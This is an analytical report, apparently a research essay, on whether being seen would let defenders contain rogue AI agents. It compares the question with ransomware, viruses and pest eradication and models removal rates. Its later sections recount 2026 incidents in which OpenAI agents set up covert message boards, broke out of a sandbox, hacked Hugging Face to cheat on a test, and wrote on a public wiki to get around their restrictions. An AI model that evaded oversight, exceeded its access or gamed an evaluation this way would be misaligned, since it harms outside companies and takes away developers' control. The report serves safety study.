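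The sequence suggests that the FBI's action removed a limit on the harm ALPHV did. A group that is making good money has a reason to avoid attention. After the seizure, ALPHV already had the FBI's attention and needed to keep its affiliates, so it had less to lose from attacking a hospital and more to gain. Police who damage a group without shutting it down may make it more dangerous for a while. But the infiltration also helped hundreds of victims recover their files, so this doesn't mean the FBI should have left ALPHV alone.

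However, nobody has established that the new rules led the affiliate to choose Change Healthcare. The affiliate may have been drawn mainly by the weakly protected portal, and the higher commission was a reason to attack any rich victim. The old rules had not kept hospitals safe either. DarkSide and REvil had both claimed victims in the health sector, according to HHS's *Reduced Threat Posed by BlackMatter*.

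ALPHV kept only one rule, the usual ban on Russian targets, and this is the best evidence that host states set limits. The group was angry enough to let its affiliates attack nuclear power plants, but it presumably still feared the Russian police. Visibility appears to matter only when the authority that sees the group is able to act. The ban also protects only the host state and friendly states, and may push attacks towards other countries.

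Rogue AI agents might show similar restraint if they could foresee that a spectacular attack would make them lose their servers. They might also abandon that restraint, as ALPHV did, once defenders were already trying to shut them down.

### Did exposure make victims stop paying?

A ransomware group earns nothing from a victim who refuses to pay. According to Chainalysis figures in Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*, 78.9% of victims paid in 2022, 72.2% in 2023 and 63.8% in 2024. In 2025 the share dropped to about 28%. The number of claimed victims rose by 50% that year, so ransom income would probably have grown a lot without this drop. The median payment also rose, from $12,738 to $59,556.

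The size of the drop is doubtful. Chainalysis connects the low rate for 2025 to the surge in victims claimed on leak sites, and if those sites were padded, the share of victims who paid would look smaller than it was. Chainalysis has also raised its figure for 2024. CoinDesk's *Ransomware Payments Fell 35% in 2024 as More Victims Refuse to Pay* (2025) reported that less than half of that year's attacks led to a payment, but the figure is now almost 64%. Chainalysis may have traced more payments since then or changed its method, and the 28% for 2025 may also rise.

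FinCEN's data cast some doubt on the idea that payments fell in 2024 because more victims refused to pay. Only 176 of its 7,395 reports concern victims who made no payment, so its count of incidents is close to a count of payers. That count fell by 2% in 2024, from 1,512 to 1,476, while the total paid fell by a third. The median payment fell by 11%, which is too little to account for the rest. The total probably fell mainly because fewer victims made very large payments.

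Chainalysis says payments declined because companies have become better at responding to attacks, regulators look more closely at ransom payments, and police and sanctions have hindered some groups. It also cites badly made ransomware, such as VolkLocker, which had a flaw that let some victims unlock their files without paying. Experts interviewed for The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* add that companies have learned that criminals often keep data they promised to delete, and that victims who pay are more likely to be attacked again.

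These reasons depend on visibility to different degrees. Detection is enough to motivate good backups, because a company needs to know only that ransomware exists, not who is behind any particular group. Sanctions work only after attribution, because a victim can't avoid paying a sanctioned person whom nobody has named. VolkLocker's flaw would have helped victims even if its makers had been unknown.

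LockBit is the best test of what exposing one group does. After the seizure of February 2024 and the sanctions against its alleged administrator in May, payments to LockBit fell by 79% in the second half of the year, according to TechRepublic's *Ransomware Payments Decreased by 35% in 2024*. Payments to all groups fell by 35% over the full year, based on the estimates available at the time. The periods differ, but LockBit clearly did worse than ransomware groups overall.

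According to the security company Malwarebytes, also cited by TechRepublic, LockBit's share of attacks fell only from 26% to 20%. If that is accurate, LockBit lost far more income than attacks, which would fit with victims becoming less willing to pay it. However, Malwarebytes counted more LockBit attacks than the year before, and many of the victims LockBit posted after the seizure were old ones. LockBit had also lost its better affiliates, who would have broken into richer companies. Exposure, sanctions and the loss of servers all came within three months, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

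The timing of the fall in ransom payments across the whole market is ambiguous too. FinCEN notes that payments fell in 2024 after the actions against ALPHV and LockBit, but that doesn't establish that the actions caused the fall. Payments in the first half of 2024 were slightly higher than a year earlier, and the decline came in the second half. That could be a delayed effect of the seizures or a quicker effect of the May sanctions. The share of victims who paid had begun to fall before either group was disrupted, so the actions against them cannot have started that trend. A direct test would compare how often victims paid sanctioned and unsanctioned groups, but Chainalysis's yearly rates combine the two.

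Police should not be credited too quickly with the fall in ransom payments in 2022. The FBI's infiltration of Hive saved victims $130 million, but even if they had paid all of it that year, the total would have been about $700 million, still well below the $983 million of 2021. Something else must have contributed to the fall, and payments reached a record in 2023.

Fraud is a useful comparison because its victims do not know they are dealing with a criminal. A company that receives a ransom note can look up the group, find out whether it keeps its promises and check for sanctions. Someone chatting with a friendly stranger about investments cannot do any of this, however much investigators know about the Prince Group. If exposure works mainly by warning victims, it should reduce ransom payments more than fraud losses, and the trends since 2021 are consistent with this. But ransomware victims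 are mostly organisations that can pay for backups and advisers, while many fraud victims are individuals, so the difference may have nothing to do with exposure.

The FBI has tried to give fraud victims the same knowledge. It estimates that Operation Level Up, a programme against cryptocurrency investment scams, has prevented more than $500 million in losses since 2024. The benefit is real but small compared with the $7.2 billion that victims reported losing to such scams in 2025 alone.

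### What happens to the profits

Ransomware might also have stayed limited because criminals reinvest too little of their income in further attacks. Affiliates keep most of each ransom and can spend it on cars and holidays, while developers have only their smaller share for improving the product. The evidence is indirect, because nobody has published accounts showing how ransomware groups as a whole divide their money.

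Ransomware groups get some of their new victims through initial access brokers, who break into companies' networks and sell the access to other criminals. Chainalysis traced about $14 million in payments to these brokers in 2025, roughly the same as the year before. That is less than 2% of the $820 million in ransoms. Groups may spend more than this on new victims, since affiliates also break into networks themselves, or less, since some of the brokers' customers are other brokers or criminals not involved in ransomware.

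Chainalysis found that ransom payments and posts about American victims were above average in the 30 days after a day of unusually high payments to access brokers. Buying more access might lead groups to carry out more attacks, but both could also have risen because more affiliates were active at the time.

Tolerated operations are probably limited more by a shortage of skilled people than by a shortage of money. The average price of access to a victim's network fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, according to the security company Darkweb IQ, which describes an oversupply of cheap access that is hard to use. Someone still has to turn that access into a successful attack and negotiate with the victim. A group that saved all its profits might therefore not grow much faster than one that spent them.

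Criminals sometimes reinvest. Conti probably started with money left over from Ryuk, and BlackMatter claimed to have spent six months developing its software. The Prince Group allegedly built compounds and phone farms, which let more workers contact more victims. Fraud losses grew while the scam industry was expanding this way, but ransom income did not grow over the same years. This fits the idea that reinvestment matters, but the only evidence here is the timing, and the two businesses are very different.

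Spending habits or a shortage of skilled people may limit ransomware, but they would do so just as much if nobody knew that these groups existed. These limits might also be absent from a rogue AI population, which wouldn't spend money on things like holidays and could use its income to rent computing power for more copies of itself, giving it more workers.

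## How fast must a visible population be removed to stop it growing?

Rogue AI agents that spent their income on more copies of themselves would multiply, because each new copy could produce others. The population would grow if the agents multiplied faster than defenders removed them, and shrink if removal was faster. Visibility would affect only the removal rate, and only if defenders acted on what they saw. Nobody has measured either rate for a rogue AI population, so the examples below use invented figures to show how fast removal would have to be under given conditions.

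### Growth against removal

Let r be the rate at which the population grows when nobody interferes, v the share of its members that defenders can see, and s the rate at which defenders remove the members they see. The population as a whole loses members at the rate v × s, so its net growth rate is

r − v × s

and it shrinks only if v × s is larger than r.

Suppose the growth rate r is 0.23 a month, so the population doubles in three months (the doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, divided by the growth rate). If defenders see every agent but remove them at a rate of only 0.10 a month, an agent lasts ten months on average. Removal slows growth to 0.13 a month, but the population still doubles in a little over five months. After a year, 1,000 agents have become about 4,800, compared with 15,800 without any removal.

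Suppose defenders see only half of the agents but remove those at a rate of 0.60 a month, so a visible agent lasts about seven weeks. Then v × s is 0.30, and the population shrinks at 0.07 a month. After a year, about 430 of the 1,000 agents are left, so defenders do better here than when they act slowly on the whole population.

| Share of agents seen | Removal rate that just stops growth | How long a seen agent then lasts, on average |
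|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.23 a month | 4.3 months |
| 50% | 0.46 a month | 2.2 months |
| 25% | 0.92 a month | 33 days |
| 10% | 2.3 a month | 13 days |

Governments often take longer than this. Sanctions on Aeza's British front company took about four and a half months. If removing a rogue agent took that long, a population that doubled every three months would keep growing even with every agent visible.

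Computer viruses provide some evidence for this kind of threshold. In *Computer Viruses* (1995), White, Kephart and Chess give a virus a "birth rate", at which an infected machine infects others, and a "death rate", at which people discover and clean infected machines. If the death rate is higher, a virus may reach a few machines but then dies out. IBM, where all three worked, had recorded virus incidents on several hundred thousand PCs over six years, and fewer than 10% of the thousands of known viruses had ever appeared in one. Kephart and White had suggested in *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) that this was partly because many viruses were below the threshold. So users often did remove a harmful program faster than it could spread, although many of these viruses probably spread poorly to begin with.

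### Agents that always stay hidden

The second example, in which defenders see half of the agents, assumes that any agent may be the next to come into view. The result changes completely if the same half always stays hidden, along with its copies.

If the population again starts at 1,000 agents, with 500 visible and 500 permanently hidden, the visible half shrinks at a rate of 0.37 a month while the hidden half grows at the full 0.23. The total dips to about 970 in the first month, returns to 1,000 before the end of the second, and reaches about 7,900 after a year. By then only six visible agents are left, so defenders who counted only those would report that they had removed almost 99% of the population.

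Agents that move in and out of view fall between these extremes. Suppose they switch at the same constant rate in both directions and each copy starts in the same state as its parent. The population then shrinks only if hidden agents come into view within about 1.6 months on average. Faster removal raises this limit, but only to about 4.3 months. If they took longer than that on average, hidden agents would multiply faster than they came into view, even if defenders removed every agent the moment they saw it.

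Pest eradication fails unless it meets three conditions, according to Bomford and O'Brien (2020) in *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*, a study written in the 1990s. Animals must be removed faster than the population grows at every population density, no animals may arrive from outside, and every animal that can breed must be at risk of removal. If some animals inherit a fear of traps, for example, trapping leaves them to rebuild the population. Byrom and Parkes, in *Applying the seven rules for eradication to pest-free New Zealand*, treat the same three conditions as critical.

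In this arithmetic, an agent is "hidden" if defenders cannot reach it, even if everyone knows where it is. An agent on a server in a safe haven might have a public address and still be permanently out of reach. So v should stand for the share of agents that defenders can both see and remove. For many of the operations in earlier sections, that share was much smaller than the share publicly known.

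The condition about arrivals may also be hard to meet. Besides copying themselves, rogue agents might recruit agents that companies already run. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, tested how readily agents take up unsafe behaviour from others. In four set-ups, agents carried out prohibited actions in at most 5% of normal tasks, but in 40% to 95% of cases when they inherited another agent's unfinished unsafe work. The experimenters gave them that work directly, so the results do not show that such behaviour would spread between agents on its own. If it did, removal might never bring the population to zero. A population that would otherwise shrink at a rate of 0.07 a month, but gained ten recruits each month, would level off at about 140 agents.

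### How often must a takedown be repeated?

The examples so far assume that defenders remove agents continuously, whereas police usually carry out one large takedown and then turn to other cases. Suppose a faster population doubles every 30 days. A takedown that removes half of it sets it back by one doubling, so defenders have to repeat the takedown every 30 days to keep the population from growing over the long run. If a takedown removes 90%, the population needs about 3.3 doublings, or 100 days, to recover.

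The table assumes that the population has reached 1,000 each time defenders strike.

| Share removed each time | Longest interval that prevents growth | Average size between takedowns |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 days | 720 |
| 90% | 100 days | 390 |
| 99% | 199 days | 215 |

Each tenfold reduction in survivors delays regrowth by only another 100 days. The most thorough takedown still reduces the harm, because the population stays small for more of the time. It also requires fewer removals overall. Halving the population every month means removing about 17 agents a day on average, compared with nine for the 90% takedown and five for the 99% one.

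If defenders repeat the 90% takedown every 180 days instead of every 100, the population doubles six times between takedowns and is 6.4 times as large at each one as at the one before. If defenders see only half of the agents and remove 90% of those, they remove 45% of the total and must repeat the takedown every 26 days to stop the population growing.

At the 100-day interval, defenders would need three or four takedowns a year against this one population. That is more than half the number of large joint operations the FBI usually conducts in a year against all its targets. Some botnets, such as Emotet, took longer to recover than the population in this example, but TrickBot took only weeks.

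The public carried out a takedown of this kind against computer viruses in 1992. Early that year, news reports warned that a virus called Michelangelo would destroy data on up to millions of PCs on 6 March. People queued around the block for antivirus software, and in the two weeks before that date they found unprecedented numbers of viruses. Stoned, then the most common virus, turned up about three times as often as Michelangelo. According to White and colleagues, virus reports then fell for a few months and rose again. The clean-up had reduced the number of infected machines without changing how fast viruses spread or how quickly people normally found them.

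Microsoft's Windows 3 caused a lasting decline in viruses that infected program files, although nobody had designed it to do so. These viruses often stopped Windows from starting, so users had their computers repaired or reinstalled everything, which removed the virus whether or not they knew it was there. Jerusalem, a file virus that was among the most common in 1990, caused only five incidents in IBM's sample in 1994. Viruses that infected the start-up sector of a disk let Windows run normally, and they kept spreading. This suggests that a permanent change in conditions, such as a check that every rented server has to pass, could do more against rogue AIs than a large one-off clean-up, and might remove agents that no one had detected.

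### When a larger group grows faster

The arithmetic above assumes that population size does not affect how fast each member multiplies. Crawley and Tanaka (2026) drop this assumption in *Ecology of AI Agents*, which considers agents that cooperate to break into computers and start more agents there. If a larger group is better at this, a population may have a critical size, below which it declines and above which it grows. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

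Crawley and Tanaka count active AI systems that can help add further systems. A controller and its subagents count as one system if they act together, and a hijacked machine does not count until an agent is working on it. The number of servers in a police announcement therefore doesn't show how far a population is from its critical size.

In each interval of time, the N agents make one joint attempt to expand, which succeeds with probability p(N). Success adds κ × N agents on average. Over the same interval the population loses a share μ of its members, because defenders shut them down or because they run out of computing power. The expected change in each interval is therefore

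N × (κ × p(N) − μ)

and the population grows only if p(N) is above μ/κ. If the agents worked separately, their chance of success would be the same at any population size, and only the ability of the individual agent would matter.

To estimate how p(N) rises, Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through many sequences of steps, most of them dead ends. More agents can explore more sequences and share what they find, but the number of possible sequences multiplies with every step, so the benefit grows slowly. Each doubling of the population reduces the remaining chance of failure by the same proportion. An exponent β, which they call the collaboration gain, sets that proportion.

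For example, let κ be 0.5, μ be 0.1 and, for groups of at least 100 agents,

p(N) = 1 − 0.9 × (N/100)^(−0.1)

Here β is 0.1, and 100 agents succeed in 10% of their attempts. The population grows only if its success rate is above 0.1/0.5, or 20%. Setting p(N) equal to 0.2 gives a critical size of 100 × (0.9/0.8)^10, or about 325 agents.

A population of 1,000 succeeds 28.5% of the time and grows by about 4.3% per interval. If a takedown removes half, the remaining 500 are less effective but still grow, at first by 1.7% per interval, and are back at 1,000 after about 25 intervals. If the takedown removes 90%, the remaining 100 shrink by 5% in the next interval and keep shrinking without another takedown, as long as the normal losses continue. In the simple model of repeated takedowns, removing 90% instead of 50% only delayed the population's recovery, but here it can end the population.

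The share that defenders have to remove depends on when they act.

| Size before the takedown | Share to remove to get below 325 |
|---|---|
| 500 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 68% |
| 3,000 | 89% |
| 10,000 | 97% |
| 100,000 | 99.7% |

Steady pressure can also raise the critical size. If μ rises from 0.10 to 0.12, the critical size rises from 325 to about 540, and halving a population of 1,000 becomes enough to make it shrink. If μ rises to 0.15, the critical size is above 1,200, and the population of 1,000 shrinks without any takedown. Agents could lower the critical size by switching to a better model. If 100 agents succeeded in 15% of attempts instead of 10%, the original critical size of 325 would fall to about 180.

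Ecologists have studied such thresholds in insects. Liebhold and Bascompte (2003), in *The Allee effect, stochastic dynamics and the eradication of alien species*, fitted a model to records of isolated gypsy moth populations and used it to simulate eradication. In the simulations, treatments that killed more than 80% of the moths easily eradicated populations that were fairly small to begin with. The comparison with AI is imperfect because scarce animals can die out partly for lack of mates, while a single AI agent could in principle copy itself.

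Chance also matters in small populations, as Liebhold and Tobin (2008) note in a review of insect invasions. In the example, each success increases the population by half at once. If a takedown leaves 200 agents, their number is expected to decline, but there is about a 3% chance that their next two attempts both succeed and bring them to about 390, above the threshold. Defenders would therefore want to reduce the population well below the threshold.

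### Do more agents really help?

No one knows whether a critical size exists for current AI agents or what it would be. Crawley and Tanaka present their model as a toy theory. To check that it was plausible, they fitted it to OpenAI's published results for 1, 4 and 16 agents on SEC-Bench Pro, a test of exploiting known software flaws. The fitted β was between 0.025 and 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did.

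The critical size is extremely sensitive to β. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, growth requires a 20% success rate, and β is 0.035, which gives a critical size of about 463. It would be about 1,800 with the lowest fitted value of β and about 90 with the highest. The test also did not measure whether agents could expand their own population. A laboratory that found a group of 16 agents unable to grow would learn little about a group of 1,000, which is why Crawley and Tanaka recommend testing gradually larger populations in controlled conditions.

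Communication could also limit growth. Crawley and Tanaka work out a case in which coordination problems eventually outweigh the benefit of extra agents. With their example figures, only populations between about 760 and 2,610 grow, so a growing population levels off at the upper limit. They note that this happens only if the coordination problems are unavoidable, and large populations could often avoid them by splitting into independent groups. Jenkins, in *Critical Mass*, derives thresholds for self-sustaining malicious activity that depend on communication bandwidth and the density of connections as well as the number of agents. If that is right, defenders could stop a population by cutting its communications, even with most of its members still running.

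In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu, Park and colleagues (2026) compared 260 configurations of models and tasks and found that once a single agent performed well enough, adding more was unlikely to help. This is only partly reassuring. Low gains from collaboration keep a group of weak agents from growing, but agents capable enough to expand on their own have no critical size below which they stop growing. A takedown that left a few of them running would only delay their recovery.

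### Adaptation, finite resources and losses that depend on size

All of these calculations assume that the population does not change its behaviour in response to removal. Bomford and O'Brien describe a 12-year campaign against feral goats on Raoul Island, New Zealand. The survivors of each annual cull learned to avoid hunters and dogs. The vegetation also recovered, which gave the goats more to eat, and their birth rate doubled. The hunters had to remove twice the proportion of goats to keep the population falling. Booter operators adapted too, setting up replacement sites faster after the second wave of seizures than after the first. If a takedown removes 90% of a population that doubles every 30 days, but the next one removes only 80%, defenders have to return after 70 days instead of 100.

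A limited supply of uninfected targets helps defenders. In the models of White and colleagues, a virus above the threshold spreads for a while and then levels off, because fewer uninfected machines remain. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) found a similar pattern in experiments with AI agents. At first each infected agent infected more than one other on average, but that number fell below one as uninfected agents became scarce.

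Slow removal is also more useful when resources are limited. Suppose growth slows in proportion to the computing power already in use. In the first example, where defenders see every agent but remove them at only 0.10 a month, the population would level off at 57% of the size it could otherwise have reached. That could still be enormous, since rogue agents could use any computing power they could rent or hijack. Each removal would also free resources for the survivors, as the culls did for the goats.

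*Share-Borne AI Virus* also found that a few agents did most of the spreading. If the same were true of a rogue population, removing those few agents would slow its growth far more than removing the same number at random. A large takedown that missed them would be much less effective than the number of agents removed would suggest.

Losses may also rise as a population grows, because a larger population leaves more traces and draws more complaints. The population could then stop growing once it was large enough for removals to match additions. A takedown would not end such a population, because the remaining group would be less conspicuous and would grow back to the same size. The population would be contained in that it had stopped growing, but defenders would still be unable to remove it at will.

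The last members of a population can be the hardest to remove. The last five goats on Raoul Island cost $10,000 each to remove, and finding the final one took 1,000 hunter-days. Bomford and O'Brien quote the ecologist John Parkes, who warned that when the aim is eradication, "an operation that kills 99% of the population is a failure". Network defenders might also struggle to justify the expense of removing the last few rogue AI agents once those agents were doing almost no harm.

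Losses may also fail to keep up with growth in a large population because an agency with a fixed number of investigators can remove only so many agents a month. The calculations assume instead that defenders remove a fixed share of the agents they see. If the agency removes 100 agents a month and the population would otherwise grow at a rate of 0.23 a month, any population below about 435 shrinks and any larger one grows. This threshold exists even if the agents never cooperate and all of them are visible. If the agency waits until there are 1,000 agents, it needs to remove more than 230 a month to shrink the population, when 100 a month would have been enough while there were fewer than about 435.

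## Have AI agents already been noticed but not stopped?

In late May 2026, OpenAI staff noticed AI agents exchanging messages without permission. The company did not shut the agents down until almost eight weeks later, and by then hundreds of them had taken part in a break-in at another company. The agents ran on computers that OpenAI controlled, so they were not a rogue AI population. But the case shows that defenders can be slow to stop agents even when they own the machines and have seen the problem.

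### What OpenAI's staff saw before July

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. It intended many of these agents to work alone and without internet access, but let them download software from a shared internal server. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note on this server asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. By 26 May agents were also using the server to reach the internet.

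Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and some cases of forbidden internet access. The team did not need to work out whose agent it was, so it detected and attributed the activity almost at the same time, which is rare in cybercrime. But nobody stopped the agents. OpenAI partly blames weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings.

On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says that responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can exploit software flaws, and found that the agents in the test were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff still advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Scanning a network may have looked normal in a test of hacking skills.

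Police often cannot arrest a ransomware developer even when they know his name. OpenAI, by contrast, could have stopped the test that day, but the people who saw the activity did not treat it as serious enough to justify stopping it.

### A shutdown that lasted three days

Heavy traffic from the agents crashed the server late on 4 July. The next day OpenAI opened a security incident, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Rebuilding the server also erased the message board, although the leaders handling the incident did not know the board existed or how much it mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July. By 8 July agents had set up a new board, this time writing messages in folder names.

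In the first section's terms, this was disruption without suppression, because erasing the board did nothing about the agents' tendency to build one. OpenAI closed the security holes it knew about, but then launched more agents running a model it had trained while the first board was in use. Its later analysis found that unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to this model.

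The new board grew quickly. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and around 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which is based on six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks.

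### Two companies with half the evidence each

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, two days after they broke in, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The company disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Its investigators could tell that the intruders were autonomous agents but not which model they ran on, Scientific American reports. Usage policies had blocked the investigators' forensic work, so they switched to an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, The Record reports.

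OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity in its systems, where agents had gained control of a group of research computers. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with a third company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. It had also found the address of OpenAI's server during its investigation.

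Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, reports that OpenAI apparently did not know its agents had hacked an outside company until Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The 19 July alert concerned OpenAI's own computers, so it would probably have led OpenAI to stop the agents anyway. But without Hugging Face's records, OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn what the agents had done elsewhere.

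### What ended the incident

The attack on Hugging Face was fading before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents' runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators they identified. The agents had also found little that helped with their tasks.

OpenAI began suppressing the agents on 20 July. It stopped the ExploitGym tests, disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down every job using this family of models. It also locked away the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and are needed to run it. Although OpenAI had full control of its computers, it had missed another version from the same family, which it found still in use and shut down on 29 July, six days later.

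On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI therefore had to rebuild the affected systems as well as stop the agents.

OpenAI says its current monitoring, which reads the reasoning agents write as they work, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But staff had already seen a message board on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and let the test continue, so another alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. A new rule addresses this more directly. After the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

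### The wiki that agents used for a month

A separate group of OpenAI agents had meanwhile been communicating in public. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues, 2026) describes about 18,000 posts by AI agents, mostly on DSE wiki, an old German site for programmers that people had edited only 20 times in the previous decade. The agents were meant to look up information on the web, and OpenAI had allowed them to read websites but not to write on them. They found a way to write anyway, and shared answers and ways around their restrictions.

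The wiki's administrator noticed the agents long before OpenAI did. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, dates the first deletions of the agents' pages to 2 June. Two weeks later the agents' activity rose sharply. On 19 June one agent worked out that the administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and made a backup page whose name started with "ZZZ".

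Visitors from internet addresses linked to OpenAI first appeared on 21 June. The agents' edits stopped almost completely the next day, and the researchers think OpenAI probably intervened. The timing supports this, although the task could also have ended by itself. If OpenAI did intervene, it stopped the edits in about a day. The administrator had been unable to stop them in almost three weeks, because deleting pages could not stop the agents and only OpenAI could switch them off.

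It also means that someone at OpenAI had seen its agents colluding on an outside website about six days before the on-call staff let the ExploitGym test continue. The on-call staff may not have known about this, since the two groups of agents were probably unconnected and different people may have been responsible for them.

OpenAI confirmed that the wiki agents were its own but disputed that their activity was hacking, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*. A spokesperson told Reuters that the activity did not belong in a report on the Hugging Face incident because it was unrelated. The public learned of the activity in September only because outside researchers had searched for unauthorised agents in late August.

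### RubyGems and the incidents found later

RubyGems, the main source of add-on software for the programming language Ruby, stopped an attack in May without knowing that AI agents might be behind it. On 12 May a member of its security team reported that the attack involved hundreds of packages. The maintainers removed more than 120 malicious packages and announced on 13 May that they had stopped the attack, according to Cybersecurity Help's *RubyGems temporarily suspends new account sign-ups due to malicious attack*. They suspended new registrations for about four days (Slashdot's *Malicious OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign* (2026)).

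Four months later three of the wiki researchers, Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx, attributed the attack to OpenAI's agents. Willison (2026) summarises their evidence in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. Many of the packages had "oai" in their names or author details, and an AI model seemed to have written the code. The packages also fetched the same kinds of files as the wiki agents, using similar tricks. Willison finds this similarity the most convincing evidence, because OpenAI has confirmed that it ran the wiki agents. The "oai" labels are weaker evidence, because anyone could have added them.

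OpenAI had not confirmed the attribution by 15 September, when Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* that the company was investigating. The researchers also found that the agents kept using RubyGems in June, according to Rietta (2026) in *RubyGems Open Source Supply Chain Security and OpenAI*. If so, the maintainers ended the attack but not the agents' access to the service.

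| Case | Detection | Attribution to OpenAI's agents | What stopped the activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message boards inside OpenAI | An OpenAI team in late May, on-call staff on 27 June | Almost immediate | Taking the server offline on 5 July and then rebuilding it failed; the shutdown from 20 July worked |
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face, by 13 July | 20 July | Many runs ended, and Hugging Face shut the agents out |
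| DSE wiki | The administrator, by 2 June | Probably 21 June inside OpenAI, September in public | Probably OpenAI, on 22 June |
| RubyGems | The maintainers, by 12 May | By outside researchers in September; OpenAI was investigating | The maintainers, by 13 May |

Volunteers soon found more sites that agents had used, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Later in September, OpenAI reported that its agents had also accessed Australian and American government databases.

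*Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that AI companies tightened their security after the summer but that their ability to detect a loss of control still lags behind their security. The wiki and RubyGems cases support this, because outsiders made both public. The message board inside OpenAI is a different kind of failure, because staff saw it twice and the agents carried on.

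### Why sceptics object to the word "rogue"

Some commentators think calling agents "rogue" hides the responsibility of the people who ran them. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism. Gina Neff, a Cambridge researcher quoted in *OpenAI says its AI went rogue and launched 'unprecedented' cyber-attack* (Cress, 2026), said OpenAI apparently had not made its sandbox secure enough.

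The investigations support much of this reading. OpenAI had set the agents tasks that some could not complete. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so they could cheat. OpenAI had also left out safeguards that it uses in its products. In a later test, running the agents with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100 times rarer.

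In *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, Higgins (2026) goes further and argues that agents did unexpected things but not restricted ones. He bases this on the government databases and on a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that a review of agents' internet use was under way. The statement does not show that agents had no restrictions, and they clearly had some in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI had blocked internet access and agents exploited previously unknown flaws to get around the block. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unauthorised or unethical. A few of those agents took no further part, but others joined in anyway.

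People set the goal and built the weak sandbox, but nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The sceptics' emphasis on OpenAI helps explain why the agents ran for so long. The delay was a failure by the company's staff and procedures, so the agents did not need to hide from OpenAI to keep going.

### Breaking out and full escape

*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking out from full escape. Agents break out when they get past the limits of the environment their developer runs them in. The Hugging Face attackers did this and also broke into someone else's systems. Sourbut considers full escape still hypothetical.

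OpenAI's agents were not a self-sustaining population. They used outside machines to relay requests and run code, but the models ran on computers that OpenAI provided and paid for. The agents also did not create new agents. More joined the board on 10 and 11 July because OpenAI had launched more test runs, and agents dropped out when their runs ended. Without OpenAI's help, their growth rate in the previous section's arithmetic would have been zero.

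These agents come close to passing the test of removal at will, since OpenAI removed almost all of them within days once it decided to. But it had been able to do so since May, and the agents still hacked Hugging Face in July. A removable population can still do serious harm if the people able to remove it do not act. Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own servers, but it could not stop them running. If agents fully escaped, their developer could be in the same position.

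## Would a visible rogue AI population be contained?

OpenAI could stop its agents in July 2026 because they ran on its own computers. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) reports Anthony Aguirre's view of how agents might come to run elsewhere. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies. He says an AI system could reach a point where "there's no one to turn you off" by arranging to run on a cloud company's hardware and either paying the bill itself or running at the expense of people who don't know it is there.

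Nobody has yet reported a rogue AI population like this, so any forecast relies on comparing it with known cybercrime. Some differences between the two would help defenders, and others would help the agents.

### The case that defenders would contain it

A rogue population should become easier to find as it grows, because thousands of agents doing skilled work would leave thousands of accounts, payments and network connections that someone could notice. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026) lists possible signs that an agent is copying itself, such as very large file transfers and unusual activity on GPUs, the specialised chips that AI agents run on. A single copy might not stand out, according to the paper, because AI companies routinely move large models and start new servers. A thousand copies would be harder to hide among that routine activity.

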